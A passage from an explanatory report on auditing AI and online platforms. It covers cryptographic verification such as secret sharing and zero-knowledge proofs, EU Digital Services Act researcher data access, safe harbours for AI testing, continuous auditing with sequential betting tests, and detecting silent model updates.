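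The first platform's count is 1,800. It picks two random numbers, 4,217 and 9,052, and then chooses a third, 8,531, so that the three add up to 21,800, whose last four digits are 1,800. It sends one number to each server. The other platforms split their counts of 700 and 2,500 in the same way. Each server adds up the three numbers it receives and publishes the sum. Adding the three sums and keeping the last four digits gives the combined count of 5,000.

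Any two of the first platform's numbers look random, so two dishonest servers learn nothing about its count. All three servers together could reconstruct it, so at least one has to be honest. The total can also reveal information. If only two platforms took part, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's.

Addition takes little computation, but running a neural network also takes huge numbers of multiplications, for which the servers must exchange messages. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the method's overhead to this communication. The basic version also assumes that everyone follows the procedure, which an auditor can't take for granted. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that, with a version that withstands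 cheating, training a small eight-layer image classifier could involve up to 5 petabytes of messages and $450,000 in data-transfer fees. The method is much better suited to computing totals across companies than to large models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The platform could run the auditor's code itself and attach a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the code correctly. It would first publish a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the contents of the log without revealing them. The proof would then show that the auditor's code produces the reported counts when run on that log. It is practically impossible to produce a valid proof for a false result, and the proof reveals nothing about the log beyond the result.

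Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied this to whole models in a system called ZKAudit. The company commits to its training data and to the finished model, and proves that training on those data produced the model. An auditor can then ask, for example, whether the data include a certain copyrighted work, and the company returns an answer with a proof. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a simple film recommender and $108 for an image classifier. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but proving a training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The system revealed the model's architecture but not its weights.

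Until recently, the method looked impractical for large language models. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, or about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

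Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that generating proofs with FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Each request of about 1,000 tokens comes with a 19-megabyte proof, which takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. These requirements are small for an audit. One H100 could prove 500 such requests in less than an hour and a half, and checking them would take about two and a half hours. Proving every reply to every customer would take far too much computing.

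FlashProve could stop a developer from secretly answering an auditor's questions with a different model. Auditors with black-box access failed to catch this kind of cheating in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. But a developer could still prove which model answered the auditor and serve a cheaper one to everyone else. Customers would need to demand proofs too, at least for a random sample of replies that the developer could not predict. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The protocol's security proofs are formal and machine-checked, but Anthropic does not promise that the running code matches them exactly.

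*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks when nobody wants to trust hardware. For high volumes, it recommends enclaves or proofs of a sample. FlashProve's overhead is consistent with that advice.

### A correct answer from the wrong data

None of the four methods can show that the platform's log is accurate. Suppose its classifier catches 80% of the self-harm videos recommended to adults but only 40% of those recommended to minors, because teenagers use slang that it doesn't recognise. If it raises no false alarms, the true numbers are 15,000 adults and 4,500 minors. Minors are then three times as likely as adults to be recommended such a video, but the platform could still prove cryptographically that the figure calculated from its log is 1.5 times.

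Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against manipulated training data, since it proves only that the company trained on the data it committed to. Facebook's dataset for academics, which was missing half of US users, would have passed the same kind of check.

A company can also choose which honest results to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. An enclave could have certified all 27 scores.

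The auditor may also ask the wrong question. If 0.9% of the videos recommended to minors promote self-harm, every minor might occasionally get one, or one minor in a hundred might have a feed in which 90% of the videos promote self-harm. The second case is much more alarming, but the auditor's code checks only one recommendation per user, so it can't distinguish the two.

### Committed data and spot checks

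Early commitments make it harder to tailor data to an audit. The platform could publish a fingerprint of its log every day, before any auditor has chosen a question. If it later removed embarrassing rows, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. A public register of every attested test, like the one Schnabl and colleagues propose, would show that a score was the best of 27 results, as long as the company could not run tests elsewhere first.

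A commitment made on the day does not help if the platform never recorded the rows. To check for missing rows, an auditor could set up test accounts, note what the platform recommends to them, and ask for proof that those recommendations are in the committed log. If the log omits 1% of recommendations at random, checking 500 gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one missing. The accounts must look like ordinary users' and use every part of the service, because accounts that never let a video autoplay would not detect a log that omits only autoplayed videos.

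Checking the classifier requires people to watch some videos. Suppose raters review 2,000 unflagged recommendations to minors and 2,000 to adults. They should find about 27 self-harm videos in the minors' sample and three in the adults', which would show that the classifier misses more of these videos among recommendations to minors. The raters don't need to know who received the videos, but the auditor has to choose the sample, or the platform could leave out the worst ones.

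To check for concentrated harm, the auditor can send a second query that counts the minors for whom more than half of recommendations are flagged. This would use more of the privacy budget, so the platform would have to agree to it. The blind spot would also affect this count, so the raters' work should come first.

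## What researchers are legally entitled to see

EU law can sometimes compel a platform to disclose information it would rather withhold, which cryptography cannot do. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to share data with outside researchers. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission has designated 28 of them, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026).

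The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or judge how well a platform is reducing them. The DSA's list of these risks includes illegal content, harm to minors, threats to elections and fundamental rights, and serious effects on mental health. A researcher could therefore study discrimination in job advertisements, but probably not the energy use of a platform's servers.

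### Public and non-public data

Article 40 offers researchers two routes, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out.

| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the service, such as public posts | What only the platform can see, such as which videos it showed to whom |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a university or other research organisation, once a regulator has vetted them |
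| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay", and live data where technically possible | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and ask only for the data they need. A commercial audit firm would probably fail the independence requirement. Vetted researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

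### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at a Polish university wants to know whether a video platform with its EU base in Dublin recommends self-harm videos more often to minors than to adults. It wants individual viewing histories, because averages could hide a few minors whose feeds are full of such videos. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), usually called the delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025 and sets out most of the procedure for requesting such data. The DSA sets the deadlines for objections.

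1. The team consults the platform's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds. It can also request data that the catalogue omits.
2. It applies through the Commission's online portal, naming its funders, describing the data, and explaining why the study needs them and how it will protect them. If it could get the data elsewhere, it has to justify the request.
3. The Polish regulator can receive the application and write an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision.
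4. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to respond.
6. A platform that still disagrees can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator can refuse to take part, and if mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.
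7. The platform gives the team access, along with codebooks and records of changes to the data.

If mediation runs to its limit, all this could take about 33 weeks, even if nobody extends a deadline or goes to court.

The platform can object only on the grounds that it does not have the data, for example because of encryption, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative. The European Commission specifies that commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but may justify stricter conditions. For example, if the platform argued that viewing histories would reveal how its recommendation system works, the regulator could uphold the request but require the team to work in a more secure setting.

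Unlike the auditors in the previous section, the Polish team would see real people's records, so the main privacy safeguards are controls on the researchers. The study does not need the minors' consent, because the team can rely on public interest or legitimate interests under EU data protection law. But the team must assess the risks to the minors, and the regulator can consult a data protection authority. The regulator can also require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. It need not be a hardware enclave. The system's operator must give each researcher a personal login, record who accesses what, and provide enough computing power for the study.

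The delegated act does not require anyone to check the data against the platform's original records, so an error like Facebook's, which left out half of US users, could happen again. A team with individual records could at least count the users, which Facebook's academic partners could not do.

### The first year of applications

In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), some of whom took part in a pilot programme with regulators, expected the first decisions in late February 2026. By mid-September, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applications had by then been open for 46 weeks, nearly three times the standard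 limit of 80 working days.

Weller explained that regulators examine applications very closely and question researchers over several rounds before considering approval. Some caution is reasonable, since a leak of teenagers' viewing histories would hurt the teenagers and could discredit the scheme. But a study of how a platform treats election news is much less useful if the data arrive after the vote.

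Many requests from researchers for public data under Article 40 have failed or are still pending, reports Bruns, citing a project at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin that tracks them. Platforms disagree about what counts as public, use very different application forms and do not always reply.

### The fine on X and other enforcement

The European Commission has concentrated on public data. By early 2024, according to EUbusiness, it had asked 17 services how they gave researchers access and had opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, partly over that access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access. According to the Commission's announcement, X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping (copying web pages automatically), and X's application process put unnecessary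 barriers in their way.

If banning eligible researchers from scraping breaches Article 40, other large platforms will also find it harder to enforce such bans. X challenged the Commission's decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026, so this reading of Article 40 may not be final.

The Commission also ordered X to submit a plan for fixing researcher access and its advertising archive. It accepted the plan on 15 July 2026, almost 31 months after opening the case.

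AliExpress, a shopping platform, made binding commitments in June 2025 that covered researchers' access to public data. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok were denying researchers adequate access. Its list of enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, shows no fine on either company. The Commission's press release of 30 November, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, covers how users report illegal content and complain about moderation, and does not mention researchers.

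The law allows much larger penalties, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). But the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that the Commission uses researchers' complaints to look for systematic breaches and will not give an opinion on individual cases. A researcher with a good complaint may therefore help to win a case years later and still not get the data.

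Researchers might do better in national courts. Pierri and colleagues cite a German court decision that would have forced X to share data with researchers, but X challenged the decision. Peers, in an overview updated in October 2026, notes that courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean only ready-made, anonymised tables of totals. The Polish team could not use such tables to find the few minors with the worst feeds.

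The Commission reads the word more broadly. Examples in the preamble to the delegated act include the content that individual users saw, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. The experimental results could be especially valuable, because a platform that has already tested whether a change to its recommendations reduces self-harm videos may have better evidence about its own effects than any outsider could collect.

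The status of inferred data, meaning a platform's guesses about its users, is less clear. Many children give a false age when they sign up, and a platform may estimate their real ages from their behaviour. If the Polish team received only the stated ages, it would count many minors as adults, and the two groups' feeds would look more alike than they are. The preamble mentions profiling and personalisation data, so the team has a good argument that it should receive the estimates. The platform could object that the estimates are guesses, which is a reason to label them clearly. It could also object that they would reveal how a confidential system works, which is a reason for stricter conditions of access.

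The catalogues were meant to show researchers what data exists. According to Bruns, Weller called them underdeveloped and highly superficial, and advised researchers to imagine what data a platform must hold to run its service. The Commission replies that catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers can request. This helps a researcher who has guessed correctly, but it is hard to explain why a study needs a table without knowing what is in it.

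### Trust, cost and regulators

While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. Both points have some force. Individual viewing histories can be far more revealing than the data platforms sell to advertisers, but the delegated act deals with this by letting regulators control how researchers work.

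In meetings with Pierri and colleagues, platform representatives were reluctant, to varying degrees, to share data directly and favoured alternatives. One was for researchers to state a hypothesis and the company to test it. This protects users, but the results can mislead. Pierri and colleagues cite Meta's work with about two dozen prominent researchers on studies of the 2020 US election. A later independent analysis found that one of the resulting papers had made Meta's platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally are, because it did not disclose temporary changes Meta had made to its algorithms around the election. The collaboration's independent observer concluded that research of this kind needs to be backed by regulation.

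Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR divided the work similarly, so those teams also depended on the company to tell them about anything unusual in the data.

Applying is also expensive. Researchers need a security plan, a privacy risk assessment and often a lawyer, and comparing three platforms takes three applications. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants, but need grants to pay for applying for data. They found no dedicated funding for these applications. They recommend standard agreements and sorting datasets by sensitivity, so that universities don't each have to negotiate the same terms. Without such help, the scheme is likely to favour large, well-funded groups.

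The work is also unevenly divided among regulators. Ireland is responsible for 17 of the 28 designated services, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and the Netherlands for six. Luxembourg, Cyprus, Czechia and Germany share the other five. Having one main regulator should make decisions more consistent, but a backlog in Dublin delays research across Europe. The Commission has set a single deadline and encouraged regulators to agree on common criteria. Pierri and colleagues add that regulators and university data protection officers need joint training, because they tend to worry about legal liability and may impose restrictions that the law does not require.

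### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA has no category for AI chatbots. Pierri and colleagues called this a blind spot in 2025, and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes an answer from search results does the same job as one that lists links. The Commission took a similar view on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can respond to prompts by searching the web, among other means. ChatGPT had a reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must meet the additional obligations that come with this designation by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

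This could let outsiders check OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in crisis. Serious harm to mental well-being is one of the DSA's systemic risks, so a vetted team could request a sample of European users' conversations, including some that OpenAI's detector had not flagged, and have clinicians judge them. Few records are more intimate, so the request would severely test the privacy safeguards. Because almost nothing that people type into a chatbot is public, the team would have to apply under paragraph 4, and nobody had succeeded by that route by September.

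OpenAI might argue that ChatGPT conversations that don't use web search are not part of a search engine. The Commission had not published the text of its decision by early November, but its list of designated services names ChatGPT as a whole, which suggests that the decision covers these conversations. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data but no right to experiment on the model. They could ask for test results or a history of changes, though they would have no clear claim to the model's weights.

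Other chatbots are covered only partly, if at all. X, Google Search and Bing are designated, so researchers can argue that the AI features inside them are covered. The Commission opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, in January 2026. Neither Anthropic's Claude nor Google's separate Gemini app is designated. A companion chatbot with two million users would fall far below the threshold, even if many of them depended on it heavily.

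For these services, researchers rely on what developers choose to offer. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give selected researchers free credits for testing their models. Researchers can use the credits to ask a chatbot more questions, but not to see how it has responded to its real users. Anthropic's pilot provided some evidence about that, though only to teams the company had agreed to work with.

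### Where researchers have no such right

*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how researchers can lose access to data when it depends on a company's goodwill. X ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track what was spreading on Meta's platforms. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, in a legal settlement that still needed court approval. The British government expects similar protections in the UK, but Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. A 2025 UK law lets ministers create a right of access by regulation. In September 2026 Boutopoulou was still calling for better access, as lead author of a report for a publicly funded taskforce on the subject.

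Researchers who have no right to a platform's records can ask its users to share their own data. In the EU and the UK, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and pass it on to a researcher. Others install a browser extension that records what a site shows them. Both forms of data donation rely on the user's consent, and they also work for services too small to be covered by Article 40.

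Data donation is weak because it depends on who takes part. About 37,000 people joined a Mozilla project that asked them to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, but fewer than 2,000 submitted a report. If one minor in a hundred has a feed full of self-harm videos, and such minors are half as likely as others to donate their data, a study of 500 minors who donated data would include two or three of them on average and have an 8% chance of including none. A platform's log of 200,000 minors would include 2,000 of them.

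Companies can also obstruct data donation. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting privacy to comply with a US regulator's order, but the regulator publicly rejected that explanation.

Scraping gives researchers a larger sample but more legal risk. In 2020, in a case brought by Christian Sandvig and other researchers, a US federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms to test it for discrimination is not a computer crime. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped its site, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2024. Small organisations may avoid research that could end in court, even if they would probably win. Scraping also captures only what a site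 displays, so it cannot show which videos the platform recommended to minors.

### A safe harbour for testing AI

Anyone can test a chatbot without asking the developer for data, but a serious test may break the developer's rules. To find out whether a chatbot gives advice on self-harm, a researcher has to ask it for such advice, and the developer's automatic filters may flag the researcher as a dangerous user. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen's accounts after Southen used them to show that the generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

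In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers voluntarily offer a "safe harbour" with two parts. The legal part is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. The technical part protects their accounts from suspension, for example by letting an independent body approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals. Several hundred people signed an open letter in support.

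Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures, because a developer can stop a study by closing an account without suing anyone, and researchers whose accounts are protected may still fear a lawsuit. The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers. Approval by an outside body addresses much of this concern, because an account that belongs to a named person with a registered project is easier to monitor than an anonymous one. The outside body should be independent of the developer, which could otherwise approve only researchers it expects to be lenient.

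Progress on protecting researchers has been slow and mostly voluntary. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but this policy does not bind companies, and research on bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks, finding that the obstacles came mainly from companies' terms and account controls. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that adopt it.

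## Keeping an audit valid while the system changes

A safe harbour protects researchers while they test a chatbot, but the developer can change the chatbot the day after they publish. An audit that correctly found no problem in March may therefore mislead someone who relies on it in June.

### Why a correct finding expires

The hiring vendor may switch to a newer language model, reword its instructions to the model, add a filter or connect the tool to another database. Any of these changes can affect who gets an interview. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the Grok chatbot with altered instructions. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. An earlier audit of the underlying model would not have caught these faults, because they were in the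 instructions.

A finding can also become outdated while the software stays the same. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that incoming data can shift after release, that people adapt to a system's outputs, and that new uses appear. If applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, for example, the hiring tool will score text unlike what the auditor tested.

A vendor that rents its model from another company may not know that something has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how long an audit of such models stays valid. In September 2025, Facchini asked models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university in the pitch. A year later, Google and Mistral had shut down their models, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service Facchini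 had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still answered under the same dated version name.

Facchini sent GPT-4.1 identical prompts in 2025 and again later. In 2025, the model offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. In the second round, this advantage shrank to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for founders with French names over white Americans disappeared. Taken together, the nine measured effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest correction for multiple tests. A third round five weeks later closely matched the second, so ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the way it ran, and the 2025 data did not record which model had replied.

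Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs, including the newer models that had replaced the old ones. But the size of the bias changed, and sometimes its form did too. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among the founders who got funding, however, the extra money for elite ones fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

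Providers often don't announce such changes in a way that an auditor can use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one covered by the company's published safety tests. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten successive releases over 19 months. Facchini found that providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of changes. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had missed its own notice period.

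### Continuous auditing, monitoring and repeated audits

A continuous audit keeps its conclusion current through ongoing or event-triggered checks. Accounting researchers proposed the idea in 1989 for checking databases of transactions. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applies it to AI and defines it narrowly as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically checks an AI system against norms and standards. The definition omits "principles" because software cannot check a principle until someone has turned it into a norm or standard.

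A company's own monitoring may use the same software for a different purpose. The hiring vendor might track its selection rates every day so that its engineers can fix faults, and it can decide for itself which gaps matter and whom to tell. This monitoring becomes part of an audit when an auditor sets the criteria, checks that the readings are genuine and takes responsibility for a conclusion. An auditor can also examine the monitoring itself. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a rubric for this, with the lowest grade for teams with no working monitoring system and the highest for teams that regularly act on alerts and interview users and other people the AI system affects.

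Repeating an ordinary audit more often doesn't make it continuous. Each audit shows whether the system met the criteria at the time, but not whether it kept meeting them until the next audit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a system that an assessor checks in January and the company retrains daily in February. Even quarterly audits may provide only "periodic snapshots of moving targets". With a continuous audit, the auditor would detect the February changes, or at least withdraw the January finding.

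Minkkinen and colleagues thought continuous auditing would mainly suit companies' internal auditors, because outsiders rarely have constant access. They found that only about a fifth of the roughly 35 auditing tools and frameworks they reviewed were highly suitable for continuous auditing. Embedded evaluators now have the kind of access that outsiders lacked in 2022, at least while the company lets them stay.

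### Conditions, reviews and triggers

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to become "living assessments". Each conclusion would come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and a list of the changes large enough to require a new check.

How often an auditor checks a condition should depend on how quickly it can change. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated checks would cover whatever can change from one day to the next, including the system's responses, its settings and the way people use it. For the hiring tool, the arrangement might look like this:

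| Condition behind the finding | How the auditor checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the sales team can block a release | Yearly interviews and a review of past releases | The finding about release controls lapses |
| The tool still uses the model that the auditor tested | Notice from the vendor, and an automated comparison of the model's responses | The bias finding lapses until the auditor repeats the tests |
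| The instructions, filters and cut-off score are unchanged | An automatic log of every change | The auditor repeats the tests that the change could affect |
| The tool selects men and women at similar rates | A running test on each new decision | The auditor investigates and warns employers in the meantime |

Defining which changes matter is the difficult part. Rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them, so Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large enough shift in a model's abilities or in what it refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. If the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted too far, the company would have to update its documentation. The company would also record any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool, in a disclosure log. The last trigger is the easiest to apply because nobody has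 to judge how important the change is.

A company could game the numerical triggers by keeping its system's answers stable on the prompts it knows about. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and letting qualified outsiders keep some secret, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that small changes can also add up without any of them setting off a trigger. Suppose the vendor must call the auditor back if an update changes the gap between men and women by more than 2 percentage points. Five updates that each add 1.5 points would widen the gap by 7.5 points without requiring the vendor to call. The remedy is to compare each new version with the one the auditor last tested, instead of the previous version. The second update would then set off the trigger. But the auditor should measure the gap independently,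 or the vendor could avoid the trigger by reporting a smaller gap.

When a condition fails, Brundage and colleagues want the conclusion to lose its status automatically until someone has reviewed it. Similar rules exist in other fields, such as aviation, where a company must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. An important advantage of automatic withdrawal is that it doesn't depend on the auditor, who may be reluctant to disown a finding or embarrass a client.

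Withdrawing findings too readily would also cause problems, because employers who received a warning every time a sensor misfired would soon ignore the warnings. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has got worse. A sensible compromise is to mark a finding "under review" when an alert arrives, and withdraw it if a person confirms the problem or nobody resolves the alert by a deadline. The status has to be public, because the vendor's customers may still have the old report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's latest audit conclusions.

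### Why weekly tests produce false alarms

Automated checks make it easy to test a system every week, but the usual statistical methods are designed for a single test. At the 5% significance level, a fair hiring tool has a 5% chance of failing each test. If each week brings a new group of applicants, the tests are independent, and the chance that a fair tool passes all 52 in a year is 0.95 to the power of 52, or 7%. It therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, and an average of 2.6 a year. Even with monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%.

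Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, would reduce the problem but not remove it. The auditor would still get 52 chances to find a gap, and would stop at the first one that looked significant.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each weekly test would then use a level of about 0.1%, and the chance of a false alarm over the year would be just under 5%. But this makes real problems much harder to detect. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply each week, and the tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 22% for women. An ordinary weekly test would detect this gap 39% of the time, while the corrected test would detect it only 5% of the time. With the corrected test, the auditor would wait an average of 20 weeks for an alarm, mainly because each test uses only that week's data.

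### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that accumulates evidence and lets the auditor look at the results at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system is unfair. If the system is fair, the auditor can't expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence of unfairness.

For the hiring tool, each round uses one man and one woman from the new applicants. Write *Y*₀ = 1 if the tool selects the man and 0 if it does not, and *Y*₁ in the same way for the woman. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses a number λ (lambda), the fraction of the stake to bet. The round then multiplies the stake by

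1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)

Suppose the auditor bets a fifth of the stake on the man, so λ is 0.2. If the tool selects only the man, the stake grows from 1 to 1.20. If it then selects only the woman in the next pair, the stake falls by a fifth, to 0.96. If it selects both or neither, the stake stays the same. A negative λ would be a bet on the woman.

If the tool selects men and women at the same rate, it is as likely to select only the man as only the woman, so a round doesn't change the auditor's stake on average, whatever the bet. But if the tool favours men, bets on men win more often than they lose, and the stake tends to grow exponentially.

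The auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. At most 5% of fair tools can ever set off this alarm, however often the auditor looks and however long the audit lasts, a result called Ville's inequality. If many auditors tested fair tools and stopped when they reached 20, their average stake would remain 1, because no round is profitable on average. No stake can fall below zero, so if more than one auditor in 20 reached a stake of 20, those auditors alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. An auditor who wanted at most 1% false alarms would wait for a stake of 100.

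With selection rates of 30% and 22%, an auditor who always bet a fifth of the stake would need about 370 pairs on average to reach 20. At 150 pairs a week, that would take about two and a half weeks, compared with 20 weeks for the corrected weekly tests. A gap half as large would take roughly four times as long, even if the auditor halved the bet to match.

A bet of one fifth is close to ideal for a gap of 8 percentage points, but a real auditor would not know the gap in advance. Betting too much on a fair tool also tends to shrink the stake. The average stake across many auditors would stay at 1 because a few would be lucky, but the typical stake would halve about every 90 pairs, leaving little to bet with when a fault appeared. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a bet of zero and use a formula that adjusts λ after each round, never risking more than half the stake. The formula takes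 time to reach a suitable bet, so the alarm would usually come later than in the example.

The researchers tested the method on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating ordinary tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms, and corrected tests were usually slower than the betting test. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the betting test still detected the change sooner than the corrected tests. These were simulations on existing datasets, so they don't show how well the method works with late or missing records from a live system.

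The test can miss brief unfairness. If a faulty update disadvantages women for a week before the vendor reverses it, the stake may rise and fall without reaching 20. The auditor could start a new game after each update, but ten separate games would have a combined false-alarm risk of up to 40%. The auditor could keep the risk at 5% by dividing the original stake among the ten games and raising the alarm when their total reaches 20. A vendor that screens for dozens of jobs has a similar problem, because each job needs its own test. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) develops tests for many streams of data at once.

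The auditor also needs to decide how large a gap to tolerate. Almost no real tool selects men and women at exactly the same rate, so a test for any difference would eventually flag almost every tool. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that tests only for gaps above a chosen size, such as 2 percentage points. It splits the stake between two games, one for each direction of bias.

### What outside checks have caught

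Chauvin and colleagues have shown that outsiders can check very cheaply whether a model has changed. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely each of several possible replies was. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers average the values from repeated requests and test whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance.

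In laboratory tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method could detect as little as one step of further training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

The researchers then checked 189 publicly available model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They detected 36 likely changes at six of those providers, slightly more than one per service per year. Most users would have had no other way to notice such a change.

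The method detects changes but does not show whether they are harmful. It can respond to new hardware as well as new training. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided them. An auditor with inside access could ask for log probabilities as a condition of the audit.

The check would work well as a trigger for a larger audit. Facchini's bias test takes 5,400 requests per model, so running it every hour would be wasteful, and running it once a year could leave a change undetected for months. An auditor could run the check every hour and repeat the bias test whenever it detected a change. At the rate of change that Chauvin and colleagues observed, this would mean one or two extra bias tests a year.

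Providers could make changes easier to detect, as Replicate does. The company hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents, and keeps older versions available. An auditor who records the fingerprint can later check whether the service still runs the audited version. Some providers discourage outside checks instead. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking or banned competing uses in language broad enough to discourage it. They want a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

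### Cost, privacy and familiarity

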